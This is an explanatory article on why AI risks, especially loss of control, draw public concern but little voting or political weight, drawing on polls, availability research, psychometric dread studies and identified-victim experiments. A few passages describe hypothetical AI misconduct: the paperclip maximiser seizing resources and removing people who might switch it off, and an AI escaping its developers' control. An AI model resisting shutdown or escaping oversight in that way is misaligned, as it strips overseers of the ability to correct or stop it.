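# How risks without vivid imagery gain or fail to gain public and political salience

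## What it means for a risk to lack vivid imagery

The salience of a risk is the weight people give it when other matters compete for their attention. It varies widely between risks and does not follow the number of people each might kill. One old explanation from psychology is that people attend to what they can picture, such as a flooded street, a crashed aeroplane or a particular child. People have no such image for some of the worst harms that researchers fear from artificial intelligence.

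Two findings from autumn 2026 suggest that far more Americans worried about AI than voted on it, and that gap needs explaining. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Six weeks later, after the November midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at one percent, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The two firms asked different questions of different samples, so the exact difference between the two numbers means little, but differences in method are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

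### Concern and salience

Vivid imagery means the concrete pictures, scenes, places or identifiable victims that come to mind when someone names a risk. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross used a slightly wider notion of vivid information, which *Beyond the Obvious* describes as "concrete, imagery-provoking, and emotionally rich". The definition here leaves out emotion because fear may move people without any picture, and including it would prejudge whether it does.

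Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when a pollster asks. Public salience is how much weight people give the risk unprompted or against other issues, for example when they name the country's top problems or choose a candidate. Political salience is how much parties, legislators and officials act on the risk or compete over it.

*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) presents a model that helps explain why concern about an issue can differ from its public salience. The model starts from a standard account of voting, in which voters rate a politician lower the further the politician's position is from their own. Each issue has a weight, *b*, for how important it is to a person, and one person's weights add up to 1. Each issue also has a gap, |*S* − *Q*|, between what the person wants (*S*) and the policy or outcome they are getting (*Q*). This gap measures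 how much of a problem the issue is. A person's most important problem is the issue with the highest product, *b* × |*S* − *Q*|.

Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who drives a school bus in Ohio. A pollster asks how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival. She says "very", and she means it. Suppose these are her weights and gaps, with the gaps on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Issue | Weight | Gap | Product |
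| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 0.55 | 7 | 3.85 |
| Healthcare | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Immigration | 0.13 | 3 | 0.39 |
| AI | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 |

AI has the widest gap of the four and the lowest product. If the pollster goes on to ask what decided her vote, Ruth says prices, and she has not contradicted herself. (Wlezien had matters like defence spending in mind. A catastrophe that has not happened fits less neatly, since the gap is then between the safety Ruth wants and the safety she thinks she has.)

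Because the weights add up to 1, AI can gain weight with Ruth only if something else loses it. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison explain in Good Authority (2024) that people have limited time and attention, so a hot summer or a flood can push crime down their list of concerns even when nothing about crime has changed. People can also hold an opinion on an issue without giving it much weight. In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), midterm voters favoured the progressive side on AI by double digits, but hardly any of them may have based their vote on it.

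Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien objects that the answers mix weight (how much people care about an issue) with gap (how far conditions are from what they want). If prices settled down, healthcare would top Ruth's list even though she cared about the same things as before. Asking for the most important "issue" instead barely helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found strikingly similar answers to both wordings and concluded that an effective measure "remains elusive". Mixing the two probably matters less for AI than for most issues, because when people report a wide gap and still rank the issue last, its weight must be small.

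Political salience can exceed public salience. Candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI on their campaign websites, according to a Washington Post analysis that Lisa Desjardins cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Politicians may be responding to a small group that cares intensely about the issue, which political scientists call an issue public. Kustov and Dennison use such groups to explain why gun control keeps failing in US legislatures despite majority support in polls.

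### Availability

Availability is a mental shortcut in which people judge something more likely or more frequent when examples of it come easily to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, K by about two to one. Yet 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to words that begin with K being easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

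Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something besides frequency makes examples easy to recall.

People cannot recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that they instead make up stories leading from the present to the event, and judge it impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They also suspected that people try only simple stories, in which few things change and the changes do not affect each other. They thought many readers would have found an accidental nuclear war more probable after watching a film about one. They also quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote that flood plain managers seemed to concern themselves only with losses up to those of the worst recent flood. These ideas are more tentative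 than the work on letters, because Tversky and Kahneman's ten studies tested judgements of frequency, and they said they were speculating about unique events.

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lecture *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argued that an "unavailability heuristic" helps to explain why societies neglect rare catastrophes. Because nobody has lived through one, he said, the public worries about them less than experts do.

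AI is an awkward fit for the idea that people don't worry about risks they can't picture, because about three quarters of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about it. Perhaps they do have a picture. The political scientist Daniel Drezner notes that superintelligent AI has no real-world parallel, and that people who think about it borrow "synthetic experiences" from science fiction. Or perhaps people can worry about something they think improbable. Either way, the simple account, in which people who lack a picture don't worry and so don't vote on the issue, fails because people do worry. A missing picture could still matter, but it would have to lower the weight people give AI without lowering their concern. Availability in its original form doesn't cover that, because it is a theory of how people judge likelihood.

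Salience also does not measure how large a risk is. Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, writes that availability makes some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". A teaching page from Queen Mary University of London gives the example of someone planning an expedition who vividly imagines many mishaps and so thinks the trip very dangerous, however unlikely each mishap is. We also can't conclude that a danger is grave because voters ignore it.

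### Which AI risks people can picture

AI risks differ widely in how easy they are to picture. The rows below run from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could be swapped.

| Risk | What comes to mind | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | A huge building near people's homes, power lines, an electricity bill | Any sight of what the AI does |
| Harm to a named child | A face, a name, the parents | Very little |
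| Sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images of real people) | The person in the fake image | The image itself, which newspapers cannot print |
| Job loss | A colleague clearing a desk | Proof that AI was the cause |
| Cyberattack | A city without power, a hospital with dead screens | The attacker |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Hospital wards, from memories of covid | AI's part in it |
| Loss of control | Robots and computers from films | A real place, a real victim |
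| Accumulative risk | Each of its parts, one at a time | The whole |

The top row is an odd case because the image is vivid, but it is of a building, which does not itself threaten human survival. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same Newsweek event, argued that broader anxieties about AI affect how people see the facilities, though he also warned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational. If Persily is right, people may direct their worry about things they cannot see at an object they can, and the local votes against data centres in November were partly about those broader anxieties.

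Job loss is an intermediate case because its victims are easy to find but its cause is hard to identify. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just begun. He also conceded that it is hard to tell when someone has lost a job to automation.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which Kasirzadeh (2024) retells in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Someone tells a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any person, to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the materials, energy and computers it needs, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Each gain in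 computing power makes it better at securing the next, and nothing slows it down.

The argument rests on two premises, neither of which involves malice. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, however silly. Instrumental convergence holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Kasirzadeh calls catastrophes of this kind "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event with one identifiable cause wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

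In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society and make one another worse, until a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already shaky markets collapse, people who no longer trust what they see cannot organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

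The blackout in that story is easy to picture, but it comes at the end and is only the trigger. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents are also a large shock, which slightly weakens the illustration, since the hypothesis needs only a modest one. The real cause is the years of erosion beforehand, which are much harder to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman's guess about simple stories applies fairly strongly here, because accumulative risk consists almost entirely of changes that affect each other. Both they and Kasirzadeh cite the systems theorist Jay Forrester; Tversky and Kahneman cite him to point out that computer simulations of interacting processes often surprise people.

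Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that past civilisations were far less interconnected, pointing to how quickly covid spread from one region and disrupted the world economy. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and answers that the complexity is an advantage because it is closer to how AI and society really interact, and that it calls for better monitoring. That answer may satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't help a voter imagine the danger.

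### Rival explanations

A missing picture is only one possible reason for AI's low salience. Six explanations compete, and more than one may be true:

- Imagery. People give weight to risks they can picture. If so, the risks at the top of the table should attract votes and laws, and those at the bottom should not, however severe they are.
- Dread, which is a group of hazard traits: catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, lack of control and gut fear. Loss of control seems to have them all. Dread could therefore explain Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but it has trouble with Buchanan's one percent.
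- Personal cost. People give weight to what they pay for. Fortune (2025) reported that voters were connecting data centres' appetite for electricity with their own household bills, and that the issue had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey.
- Trusted messengers. A warning counts for more when it comes from someone the listener trusts, and 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Persily thinks public warnings from AI executives made people more anxious all the same.
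- Party cues. Voters learn from parties which issues separate the candidates, and they credit some parties with "owning" an issue, meaning that they think the party handles it best. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the data-centre votes. Party loyalty can hardly have driven those, but the lack of a clear party divide may be why AI did not help people choose between candidates for Congress.
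- Organised interests. Groups can push a danger up the agenda through what Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades*, call "availability campaigns", which put officials under mass pressure to regulate. Money can push the other way. Leading the Future, a political network with prominent Silicon Valley investors behind it, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties.

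Data centres cannot show whether vivid imagery is what makes a risk salient, because they combine a visible building with a monthly bill and often a local ballot on which people can vote no. The cost of living is a more useful case, since inflation has no disaster scene or famous victim. In a poll of 3,000 midterm voters by Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, 60 percent put the cost of living among their top five issues, far more than chose any other issue. However, a price tag is arguably as concrete as anything on the evening news.

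## Psychometric studies: how people rate hazards, and where AI falls

Dread, one of the rival explanations above, comes from research that began in the 1970s. Psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards on a list of traits, then looked at which traits went with alarm. The list did not include how easily people could picture the hazard, so the results show how much of the alarm other traits can explain.

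*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986) traces the method to a disagreement with Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 had tried to infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already tolerated. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly right balance between danger and benefit through trial and error. He concluded that, when the benefit is the same, people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something they do not, such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues doubted his assumptions, and in 1978 they published a study that asked people directly.

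### How the ratings work

The 1978 study had 76 participants, all members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They rated each one on nine traits:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
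- how well science understands it
- whether people can control it
- whether it is familiar
- whether it kills many people at once
- whether people dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Participants also rated each hazard's overall risk. *Rating the Risks*, another account of this research, explains that each person gave 10 to the least risky item and scaled the others against it, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

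The researchers then averaged the ratings to get one number per hazard for each trait and calculated how strongly each pair of traits correlated across the hazards. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate this with four hazards and four traits.

| Hazard | Catastrophic | Fatal | New | Hidden | Average of first two | Average of last two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
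| Bicycles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A new sweetener | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| A large dam | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Loss of control of AI | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |

Each of the four trait columns has a mean of 4. For "catastrophic" and "fatal", the hazards' distances from that mean are −3, −2, 2 and 3 in one column and −2, −3, 2 and 3 in the other. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 25. Dividing that by 26, the sum of the squared distances in either column, gives a correlation of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. "New" and "hidden" also correlate at 0.96. Correlations between a trait from one pair and a trait from the other range from −0.19 to 0.19, so in this table you can't tell from a hazard's newness whether it is catastrophic.

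Two numbers per hazard therefore hold nearly as much information as four. Factor analysis is a way to find such groupings when there are many traits and the pattern is less tidy. It replaces the traits with a few weighted sums, called factors. Fischhoff's team also rotated the factors, which means they adjusted the weights so that each trait belonged as far as possible to only one factor. In the invented table plain averages do almost the same job, and the last two columns give each hazard a position on a map with two axes. (A real analysis would need far more than four hazards.)

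The nine traits reduced to two factors. In a larger study, the team later had 175 people rate 90 hazards on 18 traits, and the same two factors were again the main ones. Some studies also found a smaller factor for the number of people exposed.

### Dread and unknown risk

The two factors are dread, as defined above, and unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Later researchers often cite Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* for both.

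Hazards fell in all four quadrants of the map. Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. People dreaded nerve gas and dams but thought them well understood. They found microwave ovens and water chlorination mysterious but did not dread them, and they neither dreaded bicycles and power mowers nor found them mysterious.

Dread mattered more than unknown risk in how risky people considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings instead followed annual deaths. They ranked nuclear power twentieth of the 30 hazards, while the League members ranked it first. Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople gave estimates of annual deaths somewhat like the technical ones when asked, but meant something broader by "risk", so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the gap.

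People were thinking of a disaster when they rated nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

People can rate a hazard on all nine traits without picturing it. In the 1970s, DNA technology had caused no disaster and had no identifiable victims, yet people's ratings put it in the same corner as nuclear reactors.

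Loss of control should land there too, because it has the traits of dread and is new and poorly understood. The theory therefore predicts that people will say they worry about it whether or not they can imagine how it would happen, which fits Quinnipiac's poll.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the larger set of ratings and found two results that bear on AI. The number of deaths people expected from a hazard in an average year had almost no effect on how much they dreaded it, so people can dread something that has killed nobody. A threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of both dread and overall perceived risk, so a danger to human survival should score very high.

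Newness mattered less than the theory might suggest. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people dreaded newer risks more, but this association disappeared once they accounted for the risks' other traits. The same was true of whether people took the risk voluntarily. If this holds for AI, people do not dread it simply because it is new, and the dread should persist as AI becomes familiar.

It is unclear how much weight people give to whether a hazard can be controlled, the trait most obviously relevant to loss of control of AI. Gregory and Mendelsohn left it out because they wanted traits that a risk manager could change. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) included it in surveys of Americans about covid, mpox and the vaccines against each. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third factor for two of the four. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread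 grouped together in all four cases, as did the questions on whether the public and scientists understood the risk.

So lack of control may be part of dread for only some hazards, and we shouldn't assume that it adds to dread in the case of AI. The result challenges the original map less than it might appear to, because Fischhoff's team compared averages across many hazards, whereas this study looked for patterns in people's answers about one hazard at a time. The study recommends adapting the scales to each hazard.

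The ratings do not rule out imagery either. Participants rated dread by saying whether people could think about a risk fairly calmly or felt great dread "on the level of a gut reaction", which an image could easily cause. People may also react to a risk as they would to something similar. When Johnson and Tversky had people compare 18 hazards directly, homicide came out close to war and terrorism even though its trait ratings were very different. They speculated that the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war fuelled much of the argument over reactors. Similarly, people rating loss of control over AI may be reacting to a robot uprising they saw in a film.

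### Three Mile Island and signal value

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. It still led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues judged that these consequences were far greater than the direct damage.

Some analysts had modelled the social cost of an accident as *N*^α, where *N* is the number of people killed and α is greater than 1. This makes one accident that kills 100 people count for more than 100 accidents that kill one person each. The formula cannot explain the social cost of Three Mile Island, which killed no one, because when *N* is zero the result is zero for any such α.

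Slovic and colleagues proposed that the formula left out an accident's signal value, which is how far people take it as a sign that worse may follow, regardless of the harm the accident itself did. People learn almost nothing new about buses from a crash on an icy road, but a reactor accident can suggest that the experts do not understand their own technology.

They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Five were meant to be uninformative, and five were meant to suggest that a safety system had failed or that similar accidents could follow.

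| Less informative accident | Deaths | More informative accident | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus skids on ice | 27 | Reactor core partly melts, with no radiation outside the plant | 1 |
| Dam collapses | 40 | Botulism in a well-known brand of food | 2 |
| Hundred-year flood | 2,700 | Steering fails in a new car model | 3 |
| Meteorite hits a stadium | 4,000 | Genetic engineering workers catch a mysterious illness | 10 |
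| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway | 600 | Engine falls off a jet at take-off | 300 |

The women's ratings of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths, but their other ratings depended more on how informative the accident was. Those ratings covered how worried they would be over the next few days, how many people needed to hear about the accident, and how much effort should go into preventing another.

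This is some evidence against the imagery explanation, because the most spectacular scenes are on the left. A meteorite hitting a full stadium is much easier to picture than a fault in a steering column. But the sample was tiny, and nobody asked the women how vividly they imagined each accident.

A second study found that a hazard's signal value was closely related to its position on the map. For each of 30 hazards, 78 students rated how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning to society of similar or worse accidents to come. Those ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, unknown risk for about half, and the two together for about 85 percent.

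A hazard that scores high on both, as loss of control should, could therefore cause a large reaction after only a small accident. An AI system that escaped its developers' control for an afternoon and hurt nobody might matter more politically than a deadly failure of a familiar machine. Three Mile Island isn't evidence that this would happen without imagery, though, because television could film its cooling towers.

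### AI in the ratings

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, stayed close to the original method. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on nine traits similar to those used in 1978. The hazards were malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of passwords and other credentials, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI.

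Generative AI was the only one of the seven hazards to score high on both dread and unknown risk. But when the workers rated the overall risk of each hazard, they rated AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky.

One likely reason is that people count benefits when they rate risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that hazards that gave people pleasure or economic benefits got lower risk ratings, and concluded that the ratings were closer to risk minus benefit. Unlike identity theft, browsing and chatbots benefit many people.

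Another possible reason is that people don't rate a hazard as much riskier when they know little about it. Carbone and colleagues found only weak correlations between unknown risk and overall risk across the seven hazards, and some were not significant. In the study of 78 students, by contrast, unknown risk was the better predictor of how people would react to an accident. Together, these results suggest that an unfamiliar technology can get modest risk ratings until something goes wrong and then provoke a strong reaction, but this is a guess, since the studies were done four decades apart on different hazards and people.

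Benefits also dominated in Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people about 71 short statements on what AI might do or bring about in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated a random 15 of these developments on likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they found them.

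They then used a regression to estimate how much each rating contributes to the overall judgement when the others stay fixed. Perceived benefit had a weight of +0.710 and perceived risk a weight of −0.504. Both are in standard deviations, so they can be compared directly. A rise in perceived benefit improved people's view of a development more than an equal rise in perceived risk worsened it. The model accounted for 96.4 percent of the variation between statements.

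Perceived likelihood made no significant difference to the overall judgement, probably because of the question's wording. The survey asked people to rate how positive or negative a development would be if it came true, and so to set its likelihood aside. If so, the result is little evidence against a theory about availability, which works through judgements of likelihood.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), also by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, compared the public with 119 academic AI experts on the same 71 topics. The experts saw lower risks and more benefits. They gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much. The public's ratio is lower than the 0.7 implied by the German weights above, so the exact figure seems to depend on the analysis, but benefit counted for more than risk in both. Gabbiadini (2024) likewise found that perceived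 social value and perceived social risk push people's views of AI in opposite directions.

These results may help explain why worry about AI does not turn people against it as a whole. They are less helpful for understanding how people view loss of control, because people can weigh a chatbot's usefulness against its risks, but human extinction has no benefit to weigh.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied which failures people notice. They showed 960 people in the United States 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, based on publicly reported incidents. In one, the participant asks Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend with a nut allergy is coming to dinner. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a system's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier,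 such as developers collecting or using data badly.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people overlook what they cannot see. It is still not a close test, because a wrong answer on a screen is visible but hardly vivid, and people may know about such errors simply because they have encountered them.

Li and colleagues also left the resources that AI consumes out of their scenarios, because that problem rarely shows up in a single exchange with a chatbot. The same criterion would exclude accumulative risks, in which harm builds up over years across many systems.

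Only the German list included anything close to a catastrophic risk. At least one of its 71 statements described AI seeing humans as a threat, but people rated it on risk and benefit rather than on the full set of traits. The Italian workers rated whether the effects of generative AI could be fatal, but the definition they saw described tools that make text, images and video, such as ChatGPT. The American scenarios came from reported incidents, so they excluded any catastrophe that has not happened yet. Participants in the three studies did not rate loss of control on dread and unknown risk, so its position on those two dimensions is still a prediction.

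### Averages and worldviews

Most of these results are averages, which hide disagreements between people. A theory can therefore fit the averages almost perfectly and still explain little about why one person is frightened and another is not. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg became a prominent critic of the psychometric method on these grounds. Brauner and colleagues cite his 1998 work on hazards such as nuclear waste, in which attitudes and moral values influenced perceived risk more than cognitive factors did.

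The 96.4 percent from Germany measures how well average risk and benefit ratings account for the average verdict on each statement. It does not mean that anyone could predict one German's opinion of AI that accurately.

Slovic and colleagues checked their own data to see whether correlations between average ratings also held among individuals. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated with average perceived risk at 0.68. When they took one hazard at a time and tested whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier, the mean correlation among 95 laypeople was 0.19. The correlation between severity of consequences and perceived risk likewise fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

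They called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals and gave reasons to expect low numbers. Careless answers cancel out in an average but not in one person's ratings. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, while others use them freely. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people see it as riskier than others do. They also pointed to a study by Gardner and colleagues, who recruited people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including nuclear engineers, members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and car wash attendants. Many of the relationships found across hazards appeared again among those 367 people.

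That is a fair defence of the theory, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation between people. Dread helps explain why the public fears reactors more than bicycles, but it is much less useful for predicting which voters will fear AI.

People differ widely in how they perceive the risks of AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups based on their answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey. The largest group was "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 percent), followed by "Extreme Alarm" (29.1 percent), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 percent) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6 percent). A party seeking votes on AI would care more about the size of the alarmed group than about the national average.

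In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that psychologists focused on how individuals think and ignored the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. According to their cultural theory of risk, people judge hazards according to lasting worldviews, so someone who feels threatened by one technology will tend to feel threatened by others. If they are right, neither mental images of AI nor its perceived traits are the main reason people fear it.

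Rafe and colleagues read their results as support for this. The groups that were more worried about AI also saw local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. But people who are generally anxious, or who tend to pick the top of every scale, would produce the same pattern whatever their worldviews.

Otway and Thomas were more cynical about this research. They thought arguments about risk were really about whether the institutions making decisions were legitimate and who got the benefits and the harms. Some of the fear people report about AI may come from the same concerns, since few Americans trust the people who run AI companies.

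Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk could still inform policy, though they did not claim that psychology could settle such disputes. They added that researchers could use their findings to challenge political assumptions as well as to reinforce them. The two approaches are partly compatible. Ratings can show that people dread a hazard, while culture and politics may affect whether they act on it.

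### Hazards people raise unprompted

Psychometric ratings measure concern rather than salience, because respondents don't have to weigh a hazard against other issues. Slovic and colleagues included the question of what moves people to political action in their list of questions for the field, but they did not design their ratings to answer it.

The Italian study found a similar gap between worry and action. Of its four groups, the one Carbone and colleagues called "Concerned Bystanders" reported medium to high dread and unknown risk but did the least to protect themselves, for example by checking where a link leads before clicking. This is only a parallel, because the groups overlapped heavily and checking links is very different from voting.

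A study by Earle and Lindell, described by Slovic and colleagues, offers more direct evidence that prompting matters. Earle and Lindell asked people open-ended questions about hazardous industrial facilities. Many of the answers matched those from rating scales, but nobody spontaneously mentioned future generations, the trait that best predicted dread and overall risk when Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed the ratings. People cared about future generations when the questionnaire brought them up, but voters deciding what matters most to them get no such reminder.

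## Experiments on vivid and abstract warnings

The rating studies could not show whether imagery causes alarm, because the researchers did not vary what people could picture. Experimenters can vary it by giving similar groups different descriptions of a danger or a victim, then comparing their responses. The results support the imagery explanation less than its reputation suggests, and the experiments on AI barely test it.

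### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, produced the classic evidence that memorable dangers distort judgement. They asked people how often 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, killed Americans. In one study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters looked at 106 pairs of causes, chose the more likely one in each pair and said how many times more likely it was. In another, 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly. The researchers told 40 of these students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, to give them a sense of scale, and had them estimate the other 40 causes. Some of this group's answers are below. (The averages are geometric means, which a few wild guesses distort less than ordinary averages.)

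| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, as people would if they didn't know the figures and guessed towards the middle. That alone could explain why their estimates were too high for tornadoes and too low for strokes.

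The second error appears when two causes kill similar numbers of people. Tornadoes killed slightly fewer Americans than lightning, but the students thought tornadoes killed five times as many. They also thought homicide killed more than three times as many people as accidental falls, although the true numbers were close. After allowing for the general flattening, the researchers found that the causes people overestimated were mostly sensational and the ones they underestimated were mostly undramatic, such as asthma and diabetes. Warning people about these biases did not help prevent them.

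The imagery explanation fits lightning poorly, since lightning is about as easy to picture as a tornado. News coverage may matter more. Lichtenstein and colleagues examined 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, and found reports of 36 deaths from tornadoes, one from lightning and none from diabetes. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common.

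Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a follow-up study of two newspapers on opposite coasts. People's estimates of deaths from each cause had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each paper reported, even after the researchers controlled for how common the causes really were. They warned that this does not prove newspapers bias readers, because editors may also print what readers already care about.

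Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, questions whether the original result generalises. The 1978 team had compared dramatic and quiet causes of death by eye, so Pachur sorted 39 of the 41 causes into two groups and tested the difference statistically. The American data favoured a real difference by about 8 to 1. Two later datasets that Pachur had helped to collect, from Germany and Switzerland, favoured no difference by more than 4 to 1. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates followed the coverage only in the American data. In all three, the best predictor of their estimates was how many cases they could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances.

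If that is right, lacking personal contact with a risk may matter more than lacking a picture of it. Films often show killer robots, but nobody has lost a relative to a runaway AI. Pachur suggests that people notice where their examples come from and discount the less useful ones. The finding applies only to estimates of frequency, though, and Pachur accepts that media coverage may still influence how concerned people are and which problems they want governments to address.

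### Feelings, faces and statistics

A picture might also work by changing how people feel. With the affect heuristic, people judge the risks and benefits of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Unlike availability, this mental shortcut does not depend on recalling examples.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people judge risks and benefits by feeling. People tend to rate a technology as either risky or beneficial, although many technologies are both. This tendency grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as expected if feeling takes over when there is no time for analysis. In a second study, participants received information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. Those who learned that the benefits were high often lowered their estimate of the risks, although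 they had learned nothing new about the risks.

So a frightening image could raise someone's estimate of a danger without giving them any new evidence, and a pleasant experience could lower it. Someone whose chatbot has just helped with a difficult letter may find it hard to believe that its successors could kill everyone.

The best-known experiments on feeling and imagery concern charity. The identified-victim effect is the tendency to give more to one particular person than to a larger group known only as a number. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants five dollars for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa.

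| What participants read | Average gift, first study | Average gift, later study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story with the statistics | not tested | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by 40 percent. In the first study, the researchers also taught some participants about the identified-victim effect before asking for money. Those participants gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. Learning about the bias reduced donations to Rokia without noticeably increasing donations to the millions of people described by the statistics.

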